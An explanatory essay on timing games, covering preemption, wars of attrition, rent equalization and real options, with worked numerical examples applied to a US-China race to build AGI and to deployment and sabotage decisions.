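# Preemption games and wars of attrition between rivals who disagree about when the payoff will come

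## What a timing game is and what counts as moving first

A timing game models a rivalry in which each player chooses when to make an irreversible move. Economists developed these games to study when firms adopt a new technology, enter a market, or leave a declining one. Biologists use them to study contests between animals. More recently, researchers have applied them to the competition between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important mental work. The two governments may disagree about when AGI will arrive. If one expects it in three years and the other in fifteen, who moves, when, and how dangerous is that?

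The state that expects the payoff sooner may rush while the other lets it. The second state may instead join the rush against its own judgment, or try to stop it by force. Which of these is most likely depends on what each side gains by moving first, what it loses by moving second, and what counts as moving first.

### The payoffs and the rules

Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, give the rules in a general form for two players. A player that moves first, alone, becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. If the leader moves at time t, the leader payoff is L(t) and the follower payoff is F(t). If both players move at time t, each receives the joint payoff, M(t). So if player A plans to move at date a and player B at date b, A receives L(a) when a is earlier, F(b) when b is earlier, and M(a) when the dates coincide. All payoffs are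 in one unit and valued as of today, so a gain in year 2 can be compared with a gain in year 10.

The game ends at the first move, although a real follower would go on to imitate, catch up or buy the technology. F(t) includes the value of these later actions because it is the best payoff the follower can get from then on. For the same reason, Riedel and Steg regard it as natural that F(t) should be at least as large as M(t). A follower could always respond by moving at once, so it cannot do worse than if both had moved at the same time.

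One numerical example will serve throughout. States A and B can each commit, once, to a crash programme to build AGI, t years from now. The first mover gets

L(t) = 40 − (t − 6)²

while the second gets F = 15, and each gets M = 0 if both move together. The units are arbitrary. A state with no rival would move in year 6 and get 40. Missing that date by one year costs it 1 point, and missing it by five years costs 25.

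| Year of the first move | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 31 | 15 |
| 6 | 40 | 15 |
| 9 | 31 | 15 |
| 11 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 4 | 15 |

The peak date, year 6, is when a state expects AGI to be within reach. A state that starts a crash programme long before then spends money on chips and staff while the necessary methods are still missing. One that starts long afterwards gains less, because much of the advantage has gone. A state that expected AGI later would have the same curve, moved to the right. Even specialists' expectations differ widely. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based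 tasks by 2027. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND does not expect AGI before the 2030s. Their definitions differ somewhat, which accounts for part of the gap.

The word "once" in the example matters because if a state could cancel its crash programme without penalty, it would risk little by starting one, and its rival would learn little from the move. Irreversibility also makes waiting valuable, because a player that has not yet moved can still move later or never, and it loses that option by committing. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) takes this point from the standard economics of investment.

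A move can be irreversible even if the plan to make it can be revised. Stańczak and Struski study players who pick a date at the outset and keep to it even if the rival moves first, such as firms that book maintenance crews or schedule price changes months ahead. They show that this assumption is harmless if changing the date costs enough. The assumption fits governments less well. A state that had planned a crash programme for year 6 could bring it forward on learning that its rival was about to start, and the rival would know this. States are therefore better modelled as able to revise their plans but not to undo a move. A plan can also be a rule instead of a calendar date, such as "start once AI systems do half of our own researchers' work", as long as the state can tell at each moment whether the condition holds.

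An equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither player could do better by changing its own plan while the other's plan stays fixed. This standard is too weak for a timing game, because a plan may rest on a threat or promise that the player would abandon when the time came. Riedel and Steg therefore use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each plan to be a best reply at every date on which nobody has yet moved, including dates the players never expected to reach. Suppose State A has promised to wait until year 6, but in year 3 it expects B to start in year 4. A would get 31 by starting at once and 15 by keeping its promise. B can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to believe the promise unless something besides A's word holds A to it.

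### Preemption games and wars of attrition

The two basic kinds of timing game differ in whether L(t) or F(t) is larger. In a preemption game, L(t) is larger, so each player would rather lead than follow and is tempted to move before the other. In a war of attrition, F(t) is larger, so each player would rather the other moved first, and both hold out even when delay reduces their payoffs.

In a preemption game, players act sooner than they would like because they fear a rival will move first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms this threat can bring the first move forward until the leader earns no more than the follower. In a war of attrition, players act later than they would like, and each accepts the losses from waiting only because the other might give in.

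The example contains both kinds. The leader payoff L(t) exceeds 15 between year 1 and year 11, so each state would rather lead during that period. After year 11, L(t) is below 15, so each state would rather the other moved first, but every month of delay lowers the payoff from its own eventual move. Two rational states might never get that far without a move, since the years of preemption come first.

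In the first year of the example, following also beats leading, but L(t) is rising, so neither state loses anything by waiting and neither has a reason to move. A preference for going second is therefore not enough to make a war of attrition. Stańczak and Struski build their model on this point. Two retailers sell the same good from old stock, bought before their suppliers raised prices. While both keep the old price, both earn a margin. The first to raise its price sends customers to the other, which sells more but empties its shelves sooner. A shop that advertises a low price with nothing left to sell pays a penalty. Waiting is profitable in this game until the stock runs low.

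A single rivalry can also pass from one kind of game to the other by chance. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) gives the example of two coffee shops in one town that run the same franchise and compete each other's profits away. Either can pay a one-off cost to switch to a rival franchise, after which each shop has a market to itself. If the new market is worth only a little more than the old one, both shops want a switch to happen and both want the other to pay for it. If the shops' running costs are the same throughout, both want to be the one that switches when the new market is worth more than the old one plus the cost of switching. The two markets' profits drift at random, so the shops may be in a war of attrition one year and a preemption game the next, with quiet spells between them when neither has reason to act. In the paper's simulations, which start from a quiet spell,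 many of the runs that ended in preemption had gone through attrition first.

Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, found that players need not rush to move just because there is a first-mover advantage today. Moving now destroys the players' possible later gains, so they can wait if those gains are large enough. Stańczak and Struski cite work by Hoppe from 2000, in which a preemption game turns into a waiting game as the new technology becomes less likely to pay off, because the second firm can learn from what happens to the first.

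The ranking of L and F is disputed for AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race driven by the belief that L is far above F, because the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. But Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues raises the possibility that China's leaders would be content to see the Americans get there first, expecting to make better use of the technology once China had it. For a state with this "fast follower" view, F may be close to L or above it. Leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, and Mueller argues that these beliefs matter more for the stability of the contest than how fast AGI is really approaching. So the two states could disagree about which kind of game they are in as well as about when AGI will arrive.

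### Three ways to move first

In the models, "moving first" is a single event. In a contest over AGI, it could mean committing resources, deploying a system, or attacking the rival's programme. These actions differ in what the mover gives up and whom they hurt.

In the numerical example, a state moves when it commits resources. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the same choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where each of two countries picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. But they use "first mover" to mean the country that gets AGI first, and acceleration only improves a country's odds of doing so. If only one country accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning is below one half but above zero, so a state can commit first and still arrive second. L(t) in the example is therefore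 best read as the average value of a crash programme launched first in year t, allowing for the chance that it fails to win.

Deployment comes later, when a state has a system and must decide whether to switch it on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats this as the decisive move. The leader pays for the investment and, if the system is safe, takes most or all of its value. If it is unsafe, leader and follower suffer the same catastrophe. Tan sets the probability of safety at 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is how fast that research progresses. With λ at 0.2 a year, three years of work would give a 45 per cent chance of a safe system and ten years about 86 per cent. Deploying too soon therefore endangers both states, unlike launching a crash programme too soon, which wastes the launching state's money.

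The remaining kind of first move is an attack on the rival's programme. Mueller lists laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or fund them as possible targets. The means include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and threats. Some analysts want to use the danger of such attacks as a deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses one proposed scheme, known as MAIM, under which states would hold back from a race because each could sabotage the other's project, with physical attack as a last resort. The paper argues that the arrangement would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became so hard to sabotage or hack that only the threat of missiles was left.

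Different states may make these moves first. A state that expects AGI soon may be the first to commit resources, and a rival that declined to join in may later be the first to attack. A state's decision not to start a crash programme is therefore weak evidence that the outcome will be peaceful. The likelihood of an attack is uncertain. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is somewhat more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, which would make the leader the more likely attacker.

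Economists and strategists use "preemption" differently. To an economist, a firm can preempt its competitor by opening a shop first. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) defines a preemptive strike as an attack by a state that believes its enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than second. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and clear cases are very rare. A preventive attack answers a more distant threat. The attacker expects the enemy to grow stronger and would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq fits this description, and so in part does Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, since German leaders believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

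A preemptive strike resembles the economist's preemption in that L exceeds F and the rival seems ready to move. A preventive attack can make sense to a state even when the rival has no plan to attack, if the state believes the payoff from attacking will be lower next year than it is now. An attack meant to keep a rival from reaching AGI would ordinarily be preventive, although the line between the two can blur. RAND notes that Israel faced a long-term threat at Osirak but saw a closing window in which to remove it, and that sort of urgency is more typical of preemption. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones.

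The answer to the opening question also depends on why the two states expect different dates. They disagree, in the economists' sense, if each learns the other's view and neither revises its own. Tan considers a similar disagreement about safety, in which an actor believes its own precautions are better than its rival's. The states have private information if one knows something the other does not, such as an unpublished laboratory result, and the other would change its forecast if it heard. In that case, a rival could take a sudden crash programme as a clue that AGI is near, whereas a rival that merely disagrees would see it as a mistake.

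## Why the threat of being beaten brings the first move forward

In the example, a state with no rival would start its crash programme in year 6 and get 40. How much earlier a rival makes it start depends on whether the two can react to each other. Economists found this by analysing the same market both with fixed dates and with dates that the firms could change.

### Dates fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, considered two firms when a cost-saving technology becomes available. A firm takes profits from its competitor by adopting first. But adoption gets cheaper over time, so each firm must weigh the profit it gives up by waiting against the money it saves. Hoppe (2002) explains in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* that both firms in this model must choose their adoption dates at the outset and keep to them.

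Suppose, ignoring interest, that each firm earns 4 a year with the old technology. A firm that alone has the new one earns 10, while its competitor's profit drops to 2. Once both have it, each earns 6. Adopting in year t costs (12 − t)²/2, which is 72 today, 18 in year 6 and 8 in year 8. The first adopter raises its profit by 6 a year, so it should wait until year 6, when the cost stops falling by more than 6 a year. The second adopter raises its profit by only 4 a year, from 2 to 6, so it should wait until year 8. Over the eight years, the first firm makes 26 and the second makes 20, after each pays for the technology. From then on they earn the same.

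The second firm would lose by jumping ahead. If it adopted just before year 6, it would pay 18 instead of 8. Its competitor, having committed to year 6, would still adopt then, so the second firm would have the technology to itself for only a moment. Between years 6 and 8 it would earn 6 a year instead of 2, a gain of 8 for an extra cost of 10, and it would end up with 18 instead of 20. So both firms keep to their dates, and one does better than the other even though they are identical. The payoffs don't determine which one. Riedel and Steg remark that the players would in effect have to settle who gets which role before the game began.

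### Dates that the rivals can change

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the firms can watch each other and respond, which makes the same jump worth much more. A firm that has just been beaten has no reason to adopt in year 6, because the best date for a second adopter is year 8. The firm that jumped therefore has the technology to itself for two years and makes almost 26. Both firms know this, and neither can commit to not jumping.

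The two states in the main example are in this position, since L(t) and F already account for the follower's best response. Each state would like to be the one that starts in year 6, at the peak. If A plans to do so, B gets 15 by letting it happen and almost 40 by starting a month sooner, so B plans to start a month sooner. A can work this out, and since it would now get 15 itself, it brings its own date forward by another month.

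By moving a step earlier, a state gives up a little of the leader's payoff to avoid a much larger loss. The leader's payoff is 31 if the first move comes in year 3, still about twice the follower's, and 24 if it comes in year 2. The steps end in year 1, when the leader and the follower both get 15. Starting even sooner would give the leader less than 15, so a state that expected its rival to start in year 1 would let it. Year 1 is therefore the preemption date, the earliest time from which a player would rather lead than follow. One of the two states starts then, and each is equally likely to be the one that does.

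Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, derive the same date with a shorter argument. The first move cannot come at a time when the other player would have gained by moving slightly sooner, which in the example rules out every date after year 1. Neither state has a reason to move before year 1, so only year 1 is left.

Economists call the leader's extra profit a rent, and they call this result rent equalization. The payoffs become equal because the leader loses its extra 25 by starting five years too soon. None of that 25 goes to the follower, which gets 15 whether the first move comes in year 1 or year 6, so the two states' combined payoff falls from 55 to 30. The firms with the cost-saving technology do even worse. For them, leading and following are equally good only in year 0, so one of them adopts at once, and each makes 8 over the eight years.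 With fixed dates they made 26 and 20.

Both firms would therefore gain if one of them could bind itself not to preempt, as Hoppe notes for contests of this kind. In the example, a binding promise by B to wait for A would cost B nothing and be worth 25 to A, so A could easily afford to pay for it. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004) explain in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* why such a deal is hard to strike. Once the leader has invested, it has no reason to pay, and the follower knows this beforehand. An offer to share the benefits of AGI with a rival that stood aside would have the same problem unless something other than goodwill enforced it.

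There is some evidence that real firms hurry in this way. Hoppe cites a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new presses. A study of American drive-in cinemas, which Smirnov and Wait (2018) discuss in *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players*, found that the incentive to preempt was greatest in mid-sized markets. Early entry makes little difference to how many cinemas a very small or very large market ends up with. But Hoppe also reports a British study of computer-controlled machine tools that found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. These studies concern the speed of adoption. The prediction of exact equality between leader and follower is much stronger and depends on details of the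 model.

### Who moves at the preemption date, and the risk of a collision

One such detail is what the two states do in year 1. If both start, each gets 0. If B is certain to hold back, A has no reason to start yet, because its payoff from leading is still rising. A will start in year 1 only if the slightest delay would let B start first. In a game with monthly turns, B could threaten to start next month, but in continuous time there is no next moment at which B could threaten to start. Riedel and Steg point out that many timing games therefore have no equilibrium in which each player simply picks a date.

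Ordinary randomising does not solve the problem. Suppose each state starts with some probability per unit of time. If A waits a little longer, its leader payoff grows at the rate L′(t), the slope of the curve, but A runs the risk that B will start and cost it L(t) − F. So A is willing to start now only if B is starting at a rate of at least

L′(t) / (L(t) − F)

In year 2 the rate is 8/9 (about 0.9) a year. It is about 10 a year a tenth of a year after the preemption date, year 1, and about 100 a year a hundredth of a year after it. The rate grows without limit as the time gets closer to that date. Steg (2016) proves in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* that such rates make each state certain to start at the preemption date itself. But if both states are certain to start then, they will collide.

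Fudenberg and Tirole fixed this by enlarging the set of strategies. They treat a single date as if it contained an unlimited series of rounds that take no time. In each round, each state starts with probability a. If neither starts, they play another round at the same date.

The value of a follows from the fact that a state will randomise only if starting and holding back are equally good. Let V be what the game is worth to it. If it holds back, it gets F when the rival starts and another round, worth V, when the rival doesn't:

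V = aF + (1 − a)V, so V = F

If it starts, it gets M when the rival starts too and L when the rival doesn't:

V = aM + (1 − a)L

Putting F in place of V in this equation gives

a = (L − F) / (L − M)

Huisman and colleagues go on to derive the chance of a collision. In any one round, both states start with probability a² and exactly one starts with probability 2a(1 − a). The rounds continue until something happens, so the chance that both start at once is

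a² / (a² + 2a(1 − a)) = a / (2 − a)

At the preemption date L equals F, so a is zero and so is the chance of a collision. Thijssen (2012), in *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs*, explains how a state can still start by treating this as a limiting case. When a is tiny, the chance that exactly one state starts in a round is about 2a, while the chance that both do is a², which shrinks much faster. With unlimited rounds, a state eventually starts, and the chance that both start together approaches zero as a does.

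Matters are different if the contest begins late, for instance because neither government noticed the prize until year 3.

| Year the contest begins | Leader gets | a | Chance that both start at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.38 | 23% |
| 3 | 31 | 0.52 | 35% |
| 6 | 40 | 0.63 | 45% |

Each state still gets 15 on average in every row. The leader's advantage is lost to starting too soon when the contest begins in year 1, and to collisions when it begins in year 6. In a worked case by Huisman and colleagues, two firms find a market whose value is already about a quarter above the preemption point. A little under 30 per cent of the time, they invest simultaneously and both regret it.

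The formula also implies that worse collisions are rarer. If M were −60 instead of 0, a contest that began in year 3 would end in a collision about 10 per cent of the time, down from 35. Each state would hesitate more, just enough to keep its average payoff at 15.

Huisman and colleagues use an old result by Harsanyi to explain why governments need not literally make such a decision at random. It shows that randomising can represent players who each act for definite reasons that the rival cannot see precisely, so their behaviour looks random from outside. Steg's work justifies the rounds that take no time. He divided time into separate steps and found only one equilibrium in which both players behave alike. As the steps shrink, its payoffs and probabilities approach the ones that Fudenberg and Tirole proposed. Stepped time also allows equilibria in which the players take turns at being the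 one who would move.

Many models rule out collisions by assuming that if both players try to move at once, a coin toss picks one and the other can reconsider. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, defend this with the examples of a patent office that chooses between two applicants and small random delays between deciding and acting. The assumption matters a lot once the preemption date has passed. In year 3 of the example, a coin toss would give each state 23 on average, halfway between 31 and 15, whereas the version with collisions gives 15. Random delays could well separate two crash programmes by a few weeks. But no office chooses between governments, and a government may not learn of a secret programme in time to reconsider, so it seems worth allowing for collisions in the model.

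According to Thijssen, however, neither player will risk moving if events move too fast for them to settle who goes first and a simultaneous move would leave both worse off than following. The preemption equilibrium then disappears. On this account, a faster-moving technology could, surprisingly, weaken the pressure to preempt.

### When both can afford to wait

The rush to year 1 depends on moving first being better than anything the two states could get by waiting together. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, a late joint move is also an equilibrium.

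Suppose instead that a joint start in year 6 pays each state 41, while the payoffs before year 6 stay the same. F in year 6 must then also be 41, because a follower can always start at once. If each state expects the other to wait until year 6, it can get at most just under 40 by starting sooner, so both start in year 6. This cannot happen in Reinganum's model, where firms fix their dates in advance and always adopt at different times.

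*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg 2016) describes the Fudenberg–Tirole game in a way that shows how both firms could adopt together at a late date. At first, both firms gain by waiting. In the next period, leading pays more than following. After that, the technology is so cheap that if one firm adopted, its rival would follow at once, so the leader, follower and joint payoffs are all the same. A late joint move falls in this last period, so it can happen only if neither firm adopts during the middle one.

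The rivals may not wait, since rushing to start in year 1 is also an equilibrium. If A expects B to start then, A can get at most 15, not the 41 it would get if both waited. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, note that Fudenberg and Tirole expected players to settle on whichever equilibrium is better for both. That is reasonable if each trusts the other to see it the same way, but when waiting gains only 1 point, a small doubt is enough to make it the worse choice. Suppose A thinks B might start shortly before year 6. By waiting, A gets 41 if B also waits and 15 if B doesn't. By starting just before B might, A gets almost 40. Waiting is better only if A puts the chance of B starting early below 1 in 26, or about 4 per cent.

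In the work on discrete and continuous time, Steg also identified some intermediate equilibria. Both firms plan to wait for the late date, but each thinks there is a small chance at every moment that the other will move. That risk exactly offsets the gain from waiting. Sometimes both firms reach the late date, and sometimes one moves early.

A late joint move is possible because both sides already have something to lose. Huisman and colleagues find this equilibrium among firms that already earn profits in a market, where the first to invest would take profits from the other. It is not an equilibrium in a new market where neither firm earns anything yet, or when being the sole investor is profitable enough, however uncertain the market is. Leaders therefore could not rely on it if they believe the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, though they might if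 they expect the advantage to be modest and temporary.

### Three or more players

Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the threat of preemption always equalizes payoffs between two firms, but not necessarily among three or more. With a third firm, the first move no longer settles the contest, because the other two still race each other to move next.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler work out the consequences for firms that earn nothing until they invest. In one of their examples, a lone investor earns 440 per period, two investors earn 300 each, and three earn 150 each. Being second is so much better than being third that firms compete fiercely for second place, which brings the second investment forward. A firm that wanted time alone in the market would have to invest even earlier, when the cost is higher, for profits that are not much larger. No firm finds this worthwhile, so the first two invest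 at the same moment. If two investors earn only 240 each, firms compete less for second place, and one firm invests first on its own.

A third competitor close behind is therefore enough to make two rivals start at the same time, without any mistake or imitation on their part.

Payoffs stay equal in this model only because a firm that has not yet invested earns the same amount however many others have invested. Without that assumption, equality can fail. Smirnov and Wait mention one reason, which goes back to Fudenberg and Tirole. A third firm can make the payoffs jump, so leading may go from worse than following to better without there being a date at which the two are equal.

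### A stronger and a weaker player

Equalization also fails when the players are unequal, and the result is easier to apply in this case. Suppose leading is worth 9 points less to B than to A at every date, perhaps because B has worse chips, while following is still worth 15 to both. In year 1 B would get only 6 by leading, so it would rather follow, and A can wait. Leading isn't worth 15 to B until year 2. A starts just before then and gets 24, which is 9 more than the follower.

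With a handicap of 16 points, B becomes a threat only in year 3, and A gets 31. With a handicap of more than 25, B never wants to lead, so A can wait until year 6 and collect the full 40. Huisman and colleagues state the general rule that the stronger player moves at the weaker player's preemption date or at its own ideal date, whichever comes first. Thijssen proves a version of this rule for a wide class of games in which the value of the prize changes randomly.

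In the example, a small handicap for B gives A a small surplus, but in other kinds of race a small lead can decide who wins. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, gives conditions under which an arbitrarily small head start lets one firm preempt its rivals. The outcome depends largely on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader.

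Huisman and colleagues show that when rivals are unequal, a firm can gain from an increase in its own costs. The increase makes it less of a threat, so its stronger competitor waits longer, and the weaker firm keeps its old profits in the meantime. They also find that a slightly wider gap between the firms can stop them from waiting and moving together late. The stronger firm starts to prefer leading, the weaker one anticipates this and tries to move first, and both end up worse off, even the firm whose advantage has grown.

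A firm might want to wait for a better technology but expect its rival to move in the meantime. Smirnov and Wait show that such a firm may then move even earlier, with the existing technology, to shut the rival out. This happens only when the firms are unequal. The early move causes the usual loss from going too soon and a second loss from using the inferior technology.

Two states that expect AGI at different dates are unequal players, even if they are equally capable, because their payoffs from moving first peak in different years. Doubts about a rival's abilities also matter. Hendricks found in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* that firms with such doubts always keep some of the gains from delay and earn unequal returns.

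### When the later mover earns more

In all the cases so far, the leader does at least as well as the follower. Dutta and colleagues found equilibria in which the leader does worse. In their model, a product keeps improving until a firm releases it. One firm releases an early, low-quality version and has the market to itself for a while. The other keeps developing, later sells a better version, and earns a larger total profit.

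The first move comes at the leader's ideal date when the leader payoff peaks before it overtakes the follower payoff. Suppose that following in the example were worth 45 up to year 6 and then declined, falling below the leader payoff only in year 8. A starts in year 6 and gets 40, while B gets 45 and so has no reason to preempt. A would rather follow, but it cannot make B go first, and waiting would lower A's own payoff, since leading is worth only 36 by year 8. Because A moves when leading is worth most, no rent is wasted.

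Dutta and colleagues argue that when both players would rather be second, the established firm may well go first, although one might expect it to delay so as not to undercut its existing product. Because it has that product to protect, its best date for going first is later than the newcomer's. The newcomer can therefore show that it intends to be second by letting its own best date pass, which leaves the established firm to lead.

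Dutta and colleagues offered an example in which the later mover has an advantage whenever customers differ enough in how much they care about quality. According to Hoppe, later work with Lehmann-Grube showed that if quality improves at no cost, this kind of market always produces a race to be first. The later mover comes out ahead only when research and development is expensive enough.

Hoppe cites research by Golder and Tellis on 50 actual markets, in which later entrants were, on average, more successful than pioneers. Earlier studies had found the opposite, but they had left out the almost half of pioneers that failed.

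## What waiting is worth when the future is uncertain

In the examples so far, both states knew in advance what moving first would be worth in every year. Real investors have to estimate this, and their estimates change. A player can wait to see whether the prize grows or shrinks, so waiting can have option value even when the project would already make money. A rival reduces that value, but usually not to zero.

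### Why break-even is too early

A single firm with no rival can pay a cost I at any time to start an irreversible project. From then on it earns D·x a year, where x is demand and D is the income from each unit of demand. Demand grows at an average rate g but fluctuates at random. The volatility, σ, measures the size of these fluctuations. When σ is 0.3, demand typically moves by about 30 per cent in a year. For a government considering a crash programme, x could stand for the economic and military value of AI, as far as anyone can judge it at the time.

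If the discount rate is r, starting the project now is worth D·x/d − I, where d = r − g. The project therefore breaks even when x = d·I/D. With r = 0.05, g = 0.02, I = 100 and D = 1, the break-even value of x is 3.

Suppose the firm decides instead to invest when demand first reaches some higher level X. One unit of money that arrives at that moment is worth (x/X)^b today, where

b = 1/2 − g/σ² + √[(g/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

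The whole plan is therefore worth

(x/X)^b · (D·X/d − I)

A higher X raises the profit in the second bracket, but the profit comes later and may never come at all, which lowers the first factor. The best compromise is

x* = [b/(b − 1)] · (d·I/D)

With a volatility of 0.3, b is about 1.37 and x* is about 11.2, almost four times the break-even level.

| Firm invests when demand reaches | Profit at that moment | Value of the plan today, if demand is 3 |
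|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 67 | 33 |
| 8 | 167 | 44 |
| 11.2 | 272 | 45 |
| 15 | 400 | 44 |
| 20 | 567 | 42 |

Waiting is valuable because it lets the firm invest only if demand grows enough. The average growth of 2 per cent a year comes largely from a few long booms. In slightly more than half of all futures, demand never gets from 3 to 11.2, and the firm keeps its 100. The table also shows that a firm loses more by investing much too early than much too late. Compared with the best plan, it loses 12 points if it invests when demand is at 5, but only 3 if it waits until demand reaches 20.

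Some of this delay would occur even without uncertainty. If demand grew at a steady 2 per cent, the threshold would be 5, the level at which a year's income covers a year's interest on the cost. Volatility raises it to 11.2. Mason and Weeds (2009) point out in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* that a lone investor's threshold rises without limit as volatility grows.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose two identical firms have the same opportunity and the same beliefs about growth and volatility. A firm earns 2x a year while it is alone in the market and x once both have invested. We solve this game by starting from the end.

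Once one firm has invested, the other can no longer be preempted. It therefore faces the single-firm problem with D = 1 and waits until demand reaches x_F = 11.2.

A leader that no rival could preempt would use the same formula with D = 2 and invest at 5.6. Having to share the market later doesn't change this, because the follower enters at 11.2 regardless of when the leader invested.

Without that protection, each firm compares leading with following:

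L(x) = 2x/d − I − (x/x_F)^b · (x_F/d)

F(x) = (x/x_F)^b · (x_F/d − I)

The last term in L(x) is the income that the leader will lose when the follower arrives. The leader's and follower's values are equal, at about 54 each, when demand is about 3.4, and one firm invests at that point. This is rent equalization again, with a level of demand in place of a date. If the leader could have waited until demand reached 5.6 without the risk of being preempted, its position would have been worth 65 when demand was 3.4. The follower gets 54 either way, so the rush to invest reduces the firms' combined value by 11.

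The first firm still waits well past break-even, which is 1.5 for a lone firm earning 2x. It can wait because following is also worth something, so neither firm is under great pressure to lead. Mason and Weeds conclude that if the follower's payoff is very low, as in a patent race, the first investor moves close to break-even and most of the option value disappears.

Uncertainty affects the first move differently depending on how long the leader's advantage lasts. The last column of the next table is for a leader who keeps an income of 1.5x after the follower arrives, while the follower earns x.

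| Volatility | Follower invests at | Leader safe from preemption | First move with a rival | First move if the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 1.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 4.0 |

When the advantage is temporary, the first move comes later and later as volatility grows, much as it would for a firm with no rival. When the advantage is permanent, Mason and Weeds prove that the threshold for moving first has a ceiling, which is 6 in this example. At that level, the leader's permanent edge of 0.5x covers the cost of the investment, so no amount of uncertainty makes it worth letting the rival go first. By this reasoning, a government that expects the first state with AGI to keep a large lead permanently would see little point in waiting to find out how valuable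 AGI is.

These calculations assume that exactly one firm moves at the threshold. Riedel and Steg later supplied strategies that justify this assumption for several standard models of investment under uncertainty, including the two that follow.

### When uncertainty makes both wait, and when it hastens the first move

A rival can also lengthen the delay. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms that can each start research towards the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Once a firm starts, it has a constant probability per year of making the discovery, and the first firm to succeed gets the patent's entire value.

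When one firm starts research, it lowers its rival's chance of winning the patent, which is the usual advantage of going first. But it also makes waiting riskier for the rival, since the patent could be gone at any moment, so the rival responds sooner than it otherwise would. The leader may then have only a short time alone before both firms are racing. If that prospect is bad enough, both prefer to hold back. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

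The figures below are calculated from Weeds's formulas and the numbers above, with a cost of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of success per year for each active firm.

| Situation | First project starts when the patent is worth | Second project starts at |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | 595 | – |
| Two rivals, one preempts | 257 | 587 |
| Two rivals, both hold back | 967 | 967 |
| One owner of both projects | 642 | 1,566 |

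Both outcomes with rivals are equilibria. When the rivals hold back, research begins later than it would with a single firm or with one owner running both projects. The rivals then start at the same time, although an owner of both projects would have delayed the second much longer.

This delay is possible because the leader's research makes the follower less willing to wait. Unlike the late joint moves described earlier, it does not depend on the firms having existing profits to lose. Weeds found that joint delay becomes more likely when volatility or the discount rate is higher, or when discoveries come more slowly. In the example, lowering the volatility from 0.3 to 0.2 rules out joint delay, and one firm starts at about 213. With a volatility of 0.3 but a 20 per cent yearly chance of success, joint delay is again impossible, and the first firm starts at about 134. As success becomes almost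 immediate, the first firm's threshold falls to break-even and its option value disappears.

Weeds, like Fudenberg and Tirole, expects firms to settle on joint delay whenever it is available, but here too a small doubt about the rival can lead a firm to break away. In the example, when the patent is worth 430, a firm gets 88 if it breaks away, 90 if both wait, and 72 if it is left behind. A roughly 1 in 10 chance that the rival is about to break away is enough to make waiting the worse choice.

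Greater uncertainty can also bring the first move forward. Mason and Weeds (2005), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, showed this for markets in which the follower's arrival raises the leader's income. For instance, a second telephone company might attract so many new users that the first gains more from the larger network than it loses to competition.

After investing, a leader in such a market can expect a future gain at no further cost. More volatility raises the value of both this gain and the follower's option to wait. If the gain is large enough and volatility is low, the value of leading rises by more than the value of following, so the two become equal at a lower level of demand. In one case, where the follower's entry raises the leader's income by 10 per cent, the threshold for the first move falls until volatility reaches about 1.75 per cent a year, and climbs as volatility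 rises further.

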